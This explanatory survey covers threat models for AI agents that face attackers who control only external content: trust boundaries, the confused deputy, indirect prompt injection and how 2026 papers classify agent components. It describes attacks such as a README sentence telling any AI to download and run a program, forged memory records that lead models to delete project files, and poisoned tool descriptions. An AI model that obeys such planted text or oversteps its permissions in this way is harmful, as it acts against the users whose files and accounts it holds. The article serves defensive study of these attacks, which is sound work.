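# Trust boundaries in agent threat models: what an attacker who controls only external evidence can and cannot change

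## What are an agent, a threat model and a trust boundary?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs cause actions and the results return to it as input. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and assistants that read a mailbox and send replies. Much of what an agent reads is external evidence, which is content from people who are neither its user nor its operator, such as the author of a web page, the sender of an email, or a stranger who comments on a bug report.

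Researchers who study attacks on agents begin with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect and what they assume an attacker can do. Many assume an observation-only attacker, who can write external evidence but cannot directly edit anything else, such as the user's request, the program around the model, the tools or the permissions. Researchers disagree about how much harm such an attacker can do and whether real attackers stay within those limits. The vocabulary they use comes mostly from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s.

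### One turn of the agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. At each step, the model either gives the user a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

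For example, a programmer might ask such an agent to fix the bug in issue 212 of a public project. The programmer types one sentence, but the model receives much more because, as OpenAI notes, the end user does not write the prompt verbatim. The control logic, the ordinary program around the model, assembles the context from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), each tool's name, description and parameter schema (the tool metadata), and the programmer's sentence. The model then outputs a tool call, which in the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* consists of an identifier, a tool name and an input that fits the tool's schema. Here, the call might name a tool for reading issues and give the number 212 as input.

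At this point nothing has happened outside the model. As Anthropic tells developers, a model cannot run code, so the application runs the tool for each call and returns the result. (Some tools run on Anthropic's own servers, in which case the application only reads the result.) The control logic checks the call against the permissions, fetches the issue and adds it to the context as an observation. The observation contains the original report and perhaps a dozen comments, any of which a stranger may have written.

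According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of Codex, the prompt also includes the model's earlier reasoning and tool calls, so the second query contains a record of the first. The model outputs a call to read a source file, a proposed edit, a call to run the tests and eventually a closing message to the programmer. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) per query, so the control logic also has to keep the growing record within that limit.

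| Part | What it does | Who ordinarily writes or sets it |
|---|---|---|
| User request | States the task | The user |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | The operator |
| Control logic | Builds the context, runs tool calls, applies rules | The agent's developer |
| Model | Turns the context into text or a tool call | The model's developer, through training |
| Tools and their metadata | Carry out actions; describe those actions to the model | The operator or an outside supplier |
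| Permissions | Limit the agent's actions and resources, whatever the model outputs | The user or the operator |
| Workspace | Holds the files and state the agent may read and change for its task | The user, the agent, sometimes outside contributors |
| Memory | Keeps notes for use in later contexts | Mostly the agent |
| External environment | Supplies web pages, emails, issue comments | Anyone |

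Researchers disagree about which of these parts an attacker should count as able to reach, and the workspace gives the most trouble.

### The four entries of a threat model

Whether an agent is secure depends on what it is meant to be secure against. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* draws a comparison with the law: an act that is legal in Britain may be illegal in the United States, and a system can likewise be secure only relative to a stated policy. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) argued that designers should define the threats first and only then draw up a design that they can show to withstand them.

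A usable threat model for an agent needs four entries. One lists the assets, which Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines as things of value that need protection, from cryptographic keys to customer trust. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* list a coding agent's assets as uncommitted work, source code and its history, secrets, external accounts, and time and budget.

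A threat model also includes the attacker's goal. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They added that an intruder can modify information without being able to see it. This matters for agents because an attacker who plants text in a web page often can't see what the agent does next.

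The remaining entries are the attacker's access, which is what they can read or write in the system, and their knowledge of how the system works. For example, in one case from *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 46 attack scenarios built on ten open-source applications, a shopping agent acts for a customer of an online shop. The asset is the customer's account and order information. The goal is to make the agent email that information to the attacker, a third-party seller with access to the product reviews. *GreyZone* records the security policy, the attack objective and the constraints on the attacker separately, which is good practice. The constraints cover the attacker's role, interfaces, permitted operations and interaction limits, but there is no separate entry for the attacker's knowledge.

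An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access, though the two are easy to confuse because insiders tend to have both. The seller might have read the agent's source code, learned the system prompt word for word and rehearsed the attack a thousand times on a private copy, and would still be able to write only a review. That preparation would make the review better targeted, but it wouldn't give the seller any other way to influence the agent. Researchers call an attacker adaptive if they know the defence and revise the attack against it, and an adaptive attacker can have very narrow access.

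Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that protection mechanisms should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers, and they thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. A defence is therefore poor if it fails once the attacker learns the system prompt, but it may be perfectly good if it depends on the attacker being unable to edit that prompt, provided that something in the system prevents such edits.

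### Trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parties or components that its designers trust differently. Microsoft's examples include the line between the public internet and a private network, and the line between a user's programs and the core of the operating system. Requests that cross the line often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted. Engineers mark trust boundaries on data-flow diagrams, which also show external entities. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines these as users, third-party services and anything else outside the designer's direct control.

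The term "trust boundary" has several meanings, though diagrams may draw them all as the same dashed red line. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* discusses a 2020 paper in which Laurens Sion and colleagues explain that a boundary may mark levels of trust, assumptions about what an attacker can do, or merely where engineers have deployed the software. The blog itself suggests that a boundary exists because some control separates the parties. The difference matters in practice for agents. A line showing that the attacker cannot change the permissions can stand for either an assumption made to keep an experiment simple or a file that the agent's process has no right to write.

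Every enforced boundary depends on a trusted computing base. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that are responsible for enforcing a security policy. Calling a component "trusted" means that the security goal fails if the component fails.

Anderson had already worked out the requirements for such a base. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and the usual defence of keeping outsiders away from the machine could not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. The answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of authorised uses. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and an entry such as "read" or "write" in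 each cell. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson reasoned that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to test. Threat models for agents often omit this consequence. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. That code was therefore part of the security apparatus, but nobody could analyse it completely.

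In an agent, a permission check in the control logic can serve as the reference monitor because it can be short and can run before every tool call executes. The model cannot serve as one because nobody knows how to test a large neural network completely. If a security goal depends on the model not following a hostile comment, the model is part of the trusted computing base, even if the system diagram places it outside. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program runs with only the privileges its job requires, is a partial remedy. It limits the damage from a failure but does not prevent the failure.

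### The confused deputy

A system can check every action and still allow the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write any file there so that it could store usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

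Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to name such files. Refusing the billing file by name would mean updating the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appears. The debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, but no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. A user who wants debugging output must then give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file cannot direct output there.

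The user in this story changed neither the licence nor the compiler's code. He controlled only a single text field. The operating system checked the write and correctly found that the compiler had permission, but it did not check on whose behalf the compiler was writing. Permissions limit what a deputy can do, but within that limit a person without authority can use the deputy's authority by supplying the right text.

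An agent that reads a stranger's comment on an issue while holding the programmer's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler, and arguably a worse one. Tymshare's customer was entitled to run the compiler, whereas the commenter never invokes the agent, and the comment, as Zhou and colleagues put it, "lacks the authority to issue those instructions".

### Instructions and data in one stream

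Hardy's compiler received file names and programs by separate routes, and its code handled each in a fixed way. A language model has no such separation. The control logic joins the system prompt, the request and the observations into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. The user's request and the attacker's text are "the same kind of tokens", as the slides from UT Austin put it. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Build a tool using agent*, for example, the program returns a tool's result to the model inside a message whose role is "user", with a type field that identifies it as a tool result. Training can teach a model to give such text less weight, but the type field does not guarantee that it will.

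The same slides group prompt injection with SQL injection, an old vulnerability in which a database executes part of a visitor's input as a command. Database programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Agent developers can't simply copy that fix, because an agent's job includes acting on what it reads. The programmer who wrote "fix the bug in issue 212" wanted the issue's text to shape what the agent did.

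Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that checking every access implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". Agents make this harder because a tool call carries an identifier, a tool name and an input, but doesn't show which passage in the context led the model to produce it. The control logic can establish that the agent made the call, just as Tymshare's operating system could establish that the compiler made the write. Some designers try to supply the missing information with provenance labels, which record outside the model where each piece of data came from and how far to trust it.

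Until 2023, the literature on hostile prompts mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered the case in which that person is the victim. They gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker influences a model through content it retrieves, without access to the user's or the operator's prompt. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. In each, hostile text in the retrieved content controlled what the model did for someone other than the attacker. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also noted that the attack requires little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it, and that an attacker may need only to state a goal and leave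 the details to the model.

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks (2023)* credits Greshake and colleagues with extending earlier work on prompt injection to this indirect form. It also says they ran most of their experiments by hand, in testbeds they built themselves. The demonstrations therefore show that the attack was possible on the systems of early 2023, but not how often it succeeded then or would succeed now.

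The definition has held up better than the particular results. It originally covered more than later threat models in which the attacker controls only what the agent observes. Greshake and colleagues list web pages and emails as delivery methods, but they also include tricking users into pasting hostile text into the chat themselves, which puts the attacker's words in the user's own request.

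## How do published threat models divide an agent?

The user's request is one of several parts of an agent about which researchers still disagree, as eight threat models from 2026 show.

Two benchmarks use the simplest form of the observation-only attacker. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) assumes an honest user and an attacker who can write retrieved content and tool outputs, but not the system prompt, the application's policy, the wrapper code or the model's parameters. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets almost the same limits for agents that call software interfaces rather than browse the web. Its attacker can change emails, documents, database records and tool outputs, but not the user's query, the system instructions, the tools' implementations or the agent's parameters.

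Other threat models give the attacker more control. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), the attacker also controls part of the agent's memory. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents and lets the attacker control the task as well, because the user may be asking for malware. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two attackers: an outsider who controls content that enters the context, and a user who misuses an agent that someone else operates. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker exactly one of six carriers in each test: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, a skill (a bundle of instructions and scripts that extends an agent), the memory or an outside tool service.

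The longest lists of attackers come from two papers with a broader scope. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) covers hostile users, content, tools, insiders and other agents. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines five classes of attacker, including an insider and a supplier of corrupted components.

In the table below, W means that at least one attacker in the threat model can directly write any part of the component. S means that the authors say the component is safe, W/S means that they split it into writable and safe parts, and a dash means that they do not mention it.

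| Threat model | User request | System prompt | Model weights | Control logic | Tool code | Tool metadata | Tool results | Workspace files | Memory | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Alpay | S | S | S | S | – | – | W | – | – | S |
| Mou and colleagues | S | S | S | – | S | – | W | W | – | – |
| Leong | – | S | – | S | – | – | W | – | W | – |
| Wu and colleagues | W | S | S | S | – | – | W | W | – | – |
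| Zhang and colleagues | W | – | – | S | – | W | W | – | – | S |
| Zhou and colleagues (AgentS4D) | W | – | S | – | W/S | W/S | W | W | W | – |
| Tallam | W | – | – | S | W | – | W | – | – | S |
| Dehghantanha | W | W | W | W | W | – | W | W | – | W |

The eight threat models agree only about tool results. Dashes fill 33 of the table's 80 cells, and they don't all mean the same thing. In AgentS4D, the attacker controls only one listed carrier, so a reader can safely infer that the attacker doesn't control the system prompt. Leong describes the context as system prompt, memory and tool outputs but never says where project files belong, so a reader can't infer that the workspace is outside the attacker's control.

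Dehghantanha's row is full of Ws because it covers several attackers. An insider can edit the configuration and the system prompt, while a supplier can corrupt the model or a plugin. The "malicious content provider", who writes web pages and documents, has roughly the same access as Alpay and Alpay's attacker. Zhou and colleagues exclude attacks that combine several carriers, so their threat model does not describe one very powerful attacker either.

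The S labels for control logic also need qualifying. Tallam's covers only the component that decides on policy, because another agent in the same system may be compromised. In some products, no barrier enforces the assumption. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTKERNEL* that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shares a process trust boundary with the agents it governs.

### The model: intact weights and trusted behaviour

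Half of the papers say that the attacker cannot alter the model's weights, and only Dehghantanha's threat model allows anyone to corrupt them. The papers disagree more about whether the system's security may depend on what an intact model does with hostile text.

Dehghantanha's survey puts the model's weights and the system prompt in the trusted computing base, yet it also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs the system must validate before execution. These positions are compatible because they concern different failures. An attacker who replaced the weights would defeat the system, but a model with intact weights can still produce unsafe outputs. The survey tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

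Zhang and colleagues leave the model off their list of trusted components altogether. AGATE, their gate for tool calls, applies fixed rules with no language model in the decision path, and it gives no weight to the model's own claim that someone has approved an action. Tallam reaches a similar position by declaring the model's behaviour out of scope: the surrounding system has to block a forbidden action whatever led the model to propose it. (Tallam calls the trusted policy component the "reasoning plane", which is confusing, because it is not the model that does the reasoning.)

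Wu and colleagues rely on the model much more heavily. Their defence is a set of security rules in the system prompt, so it works only as far as the model obeys them. They tested six models on RedCode, a benchmark that includes requests for harmful commands. Their general-purpose rules cut the share of harmful executions that succeeded from 67.4% to 43.6%. The remaining attacks succeeded even though nobody had tampered with the system prompt, which the defence assumes is safe. The tests used harmful requests rather than text planted in a project, so the figures don't measure indirect prompt injection.

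Alpay and Alpay give a formula that shows where the model enters a security argument. Suppose that an observation contains a forbidden item, such as another customer's secret or the name of a prohibited action. Let q be the probability that the defence leaves the item visible to the model, and let p be the probability that the model then proposes a violation. Let δ be an upper limit on the probability that the model produces the violation without having seen the item. If a checker outside the model misses at most a fraction r of the proposed violations, the probability that one is executed is at most

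r × [q × p + (1 − q) × δ]

A defence that only adds warnings to the prompt leaves the item visible, so q is 1. Without an outside checker, r is also 1. The limit is then simply p, the model's own failure rate, and the model is fully part of the trusted computing base. To take an invented example, if p is 40% and a checker misses one proposed violation in twenty, the limit falls to 2%. The model matters less as r approaches zero. (In their experiments, Alpay and Alpay used two small models and counted only exact strings as violations, so a paraphrased secret would have escaped the count.)

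But r can be small only for violations that a checker can recognise. Leong tested an external monitor that let an agent delete files only within the scope set by a token. The monitor stopped all 83 attempts to delete files outside the scope. Yet a deputy with a valid token still caused deletions inside the scope in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor's rules allowed those deletions, so whether they happened depended on the model. Leong presents the trials as a check that the monitor works as designed, not as an estimate of its strength against adaptive attackers.

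The model in a single agent can therefore be inside the trusted computing base for some goals and outside it for others. A well-behaved model is needed to protect files within the token's scope, but not those outside it.

### Tool metadata: mostly unmentioned

Six of the eight papers do not mention tool metadata. The other two let an outside attacker write some of it, even though the operator chooses which tools to install. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker write a tool's description. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker write the descriptions and parameter schemas of an outside service, but not those of the agent's built-in tools.

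The omission matters because the model reads the metadata before it uses the tool. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that descriptions can change which tool a model prefers before any tool has returned a result. A defence that treats every tool result as suspect would not prevent this, because the hostile text is in the tool's description.

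Whether metadata is safe depends largely on who supplies the tools. When a developer ships an agent with a fixed set of tools, the developer writes both the code and the descriptions. Many agents now also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on outside servers. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that public registries contain tens of thousands of such servers, which may come from untrusted parties. Zhou and colleagues' split between built-in and outside tools follows this difference in authorship, and it seems more useful than judging all metadata the same way.

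Two of the other papers leave unclear whether an attacker can change a tool's description. Mou and colleagues protect the tools' implementations but don't say whether that includes the descriptions. Tallam lets an attacker control a tool's behaviour but doesn't mention its description, although whoever runs a hostile server would normally write the description too.

An attacker who can write tool metadata is no longer observation-only under the definition used here. Zhang and colleagues' outsider is therefore stronger than Alpay and Alpay's, though both papers are about hostile content that reaches a model, and a result against one attacker need not hold against the other. AgentS4D offers some evidence that the route matters. Zhou and colleagues found that the same persuasion technique had markedly different effects when it arrived through different carriers. They ran 328 cases on each of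 20 combinations of a model and a surrounding program, and 68.0% of the 6,560 runs triggered a sign of unsafe behaviour. Their attacker prepared one text per case and could not revise it during the run.

### Workspace files: several routes to trust

None of the eight papers declares a whole project folder trusted. Wu and colleagues come closest to calling one untrusted, since their attacker may write issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), dependencies and documentation. A coding agent encounters such material in nearly every task. Their experiments did not isolate attacks through project files, so they make no separate claim about such attacks.

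Mou and colleagues also model a hostile workspace, but in a different way. Their tools read and update a shared database of records, and the attacker can write in any free-text field there that the agent later reads. The attacker therefore reaches the agent through the same database the agent works in.

Dehghantanha treats web pages, uploaded documents and emails as hostile, but makes an exception for "vetted access-controlled corpora". The survey even places a company's private document stores in the trusted computing base, along with the software that indexes them for the agent to search. By this account, an attacker who corrupts such a store has compromised something the system's security depends on.

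In AGATE, the operator declares which workspace areas and outside destinations belong to the trusted domain, and AGATE records one of three origins for each piece of material. "Domain" material comes from a source the operator has declared. "Session-external" material enters by another monitored channel, and includes files that existed before the session. "Agent-written" material is any file the agent generated or changed. Text can't grant permissions, whatever its origin, so a statement of approval in a document doesn't count as an actual approval.

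Defenses that treat files as untrusted can also block legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues ran eleven harmless file-processing scenarios through AGATE, and it blocked at least one step in six of them, because ordinary tasks also copy text from one place to another. A programmer who wants an agent to follow a project's build instructions will find it hard to use one that treats all project text as untrusted. This difficulty helps explain why vendors and security researchers argue about what a user vouches for by opening a folder.

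### Memory: open at the start or only through the agent

Leong and the AgentS4D team let the attacker write to memory directly. The other six threat models don't mention direct access, though Zhang and colleagues let attackers use persistent objects as intermediaries between sessions. For example, an outsider might write a document that the agent summarises and saves.

Direct access simplifies the experiment, because the researcher can insert the forged record and measure what the agent does next. In one of Leong's tests, the forged record contained a claim of special authority and an instruction to delete a project's files, while another record contained an instruction to preserve them. Under a permissive system prompt, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the delete tool in 100% of 150 trials. Without the forged record, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62%, respectively, so the forgery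 explains only part of the result for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Leong also tried 50 varied wordings on 29 model endpoints. The mean deletion rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule fixed before the data came in and 12.9% under a broader rule chosen afterwards. The gap between these rates and 100% shows how much the result depends on the wording and the scoring. Neither experiment measures how often an outsider could get such a record into memory, so the results can't be assumed to apply to an attacker who writes only web pages.

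Zou and colleagues, by contrast, put memory in the protected core of their proposed operating system for agents. This protection is a goal of their design, and they don't claim that memory is safe in current products. Their motivating example is a hostile comment on a pull request that an agent summarises, stores and later retrieves as trusted context. Chen and colleagues found that none of the twelve defences they compared explicitly protects the integrity of stored memory, so a threat model that marked memory as safe today would assume something these defences do not enforce.

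### Broader maps of the boundaries

Some researchers map the trust boundaries of the whole system without assigning an attacker to each boundary. Dehghantanha's survey singles out two boundaries, one where outside content enters the model's context and one where the model's free-form output reaches the programs that carry out actions. An attack through a web page usually has to cross both, so a designer can stop it at either one.

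Chen and colleagues draw seven boundaries:

- between the user and the agent, where a request may be ambiguous;
- between content and the agent, where web pages, documents and tool outputs come in;
- between planning and execution, where a proposal becomes an action;
- between the agent and a tool, whose real behaviour may exceed its description;
- between the running tool and the host machine, with its files and credentials;
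- between memory and future sessions;
- between the supply chain and the organisation that installs its products.

The sixth of these separates two moments, which a diagram of components tends not to show. Text that an agent stores on Monday may influence a task on Friday, when nobody remembers where it came from.

Of the review's 50 papers, 17 cover the boundary between content and agent, 8 cover the one between agent and tool, and only 2 deal with registries and the supply chain. None of the ten benchmarks in the review models a declaration of what a tool is permitted to do. That may be why half the threat models in the table have a dash under permissions. The paper counts are rough because some of the boundary names used in them don't match the review's own list of seven, and 37 of the 50 papers are preprints.

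Jing and colleagues instead draw five boundaries, separating the agent from its user, its tools, its execution channels, other agents and the outside environment. They assign each attack to the boundary where isolation first fails. They therefore place hidden instructions in a tool's output at the tool boundary, whereas Chen and colleagues place them at the content boundary. Because of such differences, counts of attacks "at the tool boundary" from the two reviews are not comparable.

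AgentKernel, a design by Zou and colleagues, has only three domains. The Input World is untrusted by default and contains user instructions, other agents, tool outputs, web content and system events. The Agent Core is protected and holds the reasoning engine, context, memory and session record. The Output World contains tool execution, data destinations and tasks passed to other agents, and all of it is meant to be auditable and run with the least privilege it needs. A security kernel checks everything that passes between domains.

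Oddly, the user's request starts on the same side as a stranger's web page in this scheme. That suits a company that wants to check what its staff ask an agent to do, but it suits a personal assistant less well, because the user's request is the only source for its task. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their second attacker, noting that the separation between operator and user does not apply when they are the same person.

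NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning instead classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD, the part on generative AI covers supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. Classifying by attacker has the advantage of not requiring an agreed diagram of the agent. For example, planting text for an agent to retrieve is indirect prompt injection wherever the designer drew the boundaries. However, a designer can't use this classification to decide whether a particular folder should count as safe.

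### One README file under several divisions

An example from Dehghantanha shows the differences. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up on the user's machine. The assistant chooses a project, clones it (copies its files to the machine) and begins the setup. An attacker has added a sentence to the project's README, its introductory file, telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program.

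Before the assistant clones the project, the README is a page on a public website, and all eight threat models classify it as text that an attacker can write. Cloning doesn't change the text, but it puts a copy in a folder that the assistant may read and edit.

Moving the text into a project's README makes no difference for Alpay and Alpay, because it still reaches the model as retrieved content or tool output. Wu and colleagues would call it project documentation, which they also treat as attacker-controlled. AgentS4D labels text by its immediate carrier, so the same words would count as a web page if the agent fetched them from a link and as an uploaded resource if they came with the task. Under AGATE, the README is domain material if the operator has declared the source of the project part of the trusted domain, and session-external otherwise.

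Dehghantanha treats the cloned README as hostile but includes the private store that the company's agents search in the trusted computing base. Suppose the user's company likes the project, copies it to an internal server and adds its documentation to that store. The sentence in the README then changes from external evidence to trusted material, even though only its location has changed unless somebody read the file before adding it. The trust boundary therefore depends on what counts as "vetted".

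These divisions conflict partly because "workspace" describes what the agent may change, while "external evidence" describes who could have written the text. A cloned README is both, so a threat model that puts each file in only one category will misclassify it. This is also true if the attacker's text in the README contains no instruction and only names the wrong package as the official one.

A provenance label that records who could have written the text would survive the move better than one that records the folder. The agent can still blur that record by copying the README's sentence into a setup script in the workspace, because the script's last author is then the agent. Zhang and colleagues anticipate this with a rule that text does not gain authority to execute or to leave the system just because the agent wrote it.

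## What can an attacker who writes only external evidence change directly?

The attacker in the README example wrote only one sentence in one file. If a hostile program ran afterward, the assistant ran it. Formal models of these attacks separate the attacker's edit to something the agent reads from all the other changes, which the agent makes itself. The damage depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do, so the size of the edit is a poor guide to it.

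### One step and one edit

At step t, the model receives a context

cₜ = (s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here, s is the system prompt and tool metadata, u is the user's request, the a's are the agent's earlier actions, and the o's are the resulting observations. The model picks an action aₜ based on the context cₜ, the control logic runs it, and the environment returns oₜ, which is added to the context for the next step.

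Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, use nearly the same notation. Their attacker controls one outside source, such as an email body or a web page, and replaces its content with a payload p, so that oₜ = p. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, define a narrower edit:

õₜ = oₜ[f ← p]

The attacker can replace the value of one component, f, of the observation oₜ with a payload, p. The component can be a named field in a structured record or a stretch of text in an email, file or web page. The payload must have the same type as the value it replaces, so a text field still holds text. The rest of the observation, the earlier turns, the tool definitions and the agent's instructions stay the same.

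In their example, a user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. A tool returns a listing with a name, a rating and some descriptive tags for each restaurant. The attacker owns a restaurant with a rating of 3.9 and writes its tags. The ratings come from the platform, so the attacker can change neither the 3.9 nor a competitor's 4.5. (Payloads confined to one component still succeeded in most of the team's tests on undefended agents.)

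A payload in oₜ first reaches the model in cₜ₊₁, so the earliest action it can affect is aₜ₊₁. It stays in the context until the control logic trims the record. It may also change the agent's actions, and through them later observations. For example, if the payload leads the agent to delete a file, the next directory listing will be shorter, even though the attacker never edited the listing.

"Everything else stays fixed" therefore applies only to the attacker's own edits, and the rest of the run can still change. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly for its benchmark, adding that the attacker has no direct access to the agent's tool permissions and can cause an unauthorised action only through the agent.

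### Fields that an outsider could write

The formula alone would let f be anything, including a bank balance. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore require a "credible control boundary", meaning that an outside party in the environment must plausibly be able to write the component. A merchant can write product metadata, and a sender can write the body of an email. The address that a mail system has authenticated doesn't qualify, because the sender can't choose it.

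Without this requirement, a researcher could get alarming results from an attacker who doesn't need the agent. For example, someone who controls an online shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every customer, human or machine, so an experiment in which an agent types a card number into that page reveals little about the agent.

In each of the 90 test cases in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has a legitimate role, such as a company's vendor, a contributor to an open-source project or a buyer in a marketplace. The attacker may write only in a source that the role normally controls, and the agent must have an ordinary reason to read that source. In one case, a buyer writes the evidence for a dispute over a damaged item before the run starts. The buyer can't change the platform's order record, which authorises a refund of $899.99,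 or intercept the agent's tool calls.

Being able to write a field doesn't by itself give someone the authority to settle what it says. The buyer in that case is the right source for the buyer's reasons but has no authority over the amount. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues use "prompt injection" for content meant to influence a decision that its source isn't authorised to determine, and "misinformation" for a false statement on a subject that the source is authorised to determine. Detecting misinformation ordinarily takes independent evidence. Both pass the credible-control test, because the buyer did write the field.

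Threat models that let the attacker write in the same places can still differ widely in what the attacker knows. The buyer knows how the marketplace works but not the exact task that the agent has received. The attacker in *IterInject* doesn't see the user's instruction either, but can watch the agent's visible actions and adjust the payload. Kariyappa and colleagues deliberately assume a stronger attacker, who gets feedback on the agent's reasoning after every failed attempt. All these attackers are confined to one source or component, but a success rate from Kariyappa and colleagues' setting would overstate the danger from the buyer.

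### Degrees of control over observations

The weakest attacker can only add text at one place. Gong and colleagues let this attacker insert text at a designated point in a document, message or tool result, but not edit, delete, replace or reorder the existing text. A stranger who comments on a bug report is in this position. The original report remains in the context, where the model can compare it with the comment.

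An attacker who can replace a field can also remove true information from it. For example, a seller can delete the sentence in a product description saying that the charger is sold separately, but a reviewer of the product can't. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, makes a related distinction between a site's users, who can post a listing or a comment, and its owner, who can alter anything on the page, including individual pixels.

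A stronger attacker can choose which documents the agent sees. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker has tampered with the retriever, the program that selects passages for an agent to read, so that it promotes irrelevant passages over the ones that would answer the question. An agent bases its next query partly on what it has just read, so the missing evidence also misdirects later searches. This attacker has changed a tool and is no longer observation-only.

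But an outsider can sometimes cause an omission just by publishing text. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) describes tests on 452 queries in which the attacker added one-sided passages to the collection being searched. Depending on how many passages the attacker added, an undefended retriever lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant passages from its top five results. *Someone Hid It* (2026) describes how text added to sites that accept public content or replies can hide a document from retrieval systems based on language models. So the ranking isn't strict, because an attacker who can only add text to a collection may still control what is missing from an observation.

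The strongest attacker of this kind can rewrite every tool result. *AttriGuard* (2026) comes close, allowing arbitrary payloads in observations at any step and across several steps. *Kairos* (2026) defines the attacker's reach as every input that the operator hasn't declared trusted. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), a compromised tool server can replace "true" with "false" in the result of a safety check. In 81.9% of the attacks in that study's main dataset, the attacker also changed the tools' inputs, which an observation-only attacker can't do.

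*CounterSteer* (2026) calls control of content "only through those tool results" the standard setting for indirect prompt injection. That description covers both an attacker who adds one comment and an attacker who rewrites everything. An agent that has read one hostile comment can still check it against the rest of the project, but an agent whose every tool result may be false has nothing reliable to check a claim against. Readers therefore need to know how much the attacker controls before they compare success rates from two papers.

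### False reports and planted text

An observation can mislead an agent even when the tool that produced it works perfectly. Suppose an attacker, posing as a supplier, sends an email falsely saying that the supplier has changed banks. The mail tool returns the email exactly as it arrived, so the false claim comes from the attacker's text, not from the tool. The attacker in *ToolHazard* works this way, by writing in records that the agent later reads.

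*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) includes the opposite case, in which the attacker alters a tool's output before the agent receives it. The email the agent reads might differ from the one in the inbox, or might not exist there at all. The model could receive exactly the same characters as it would if the attacker had sent a real email, so a test that measures only the model's reaction would give the same result for both attacks.

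A planted email and an altered report of the mailbox require different checks. Opening a planted email again, or in another mail program, returns the same text, so the agent can expose the falsehood only by comparing it with a record the attacker doesn't control, such as bank details confirmed last year. The agent could detect an altered report by reading the mailbox another way.

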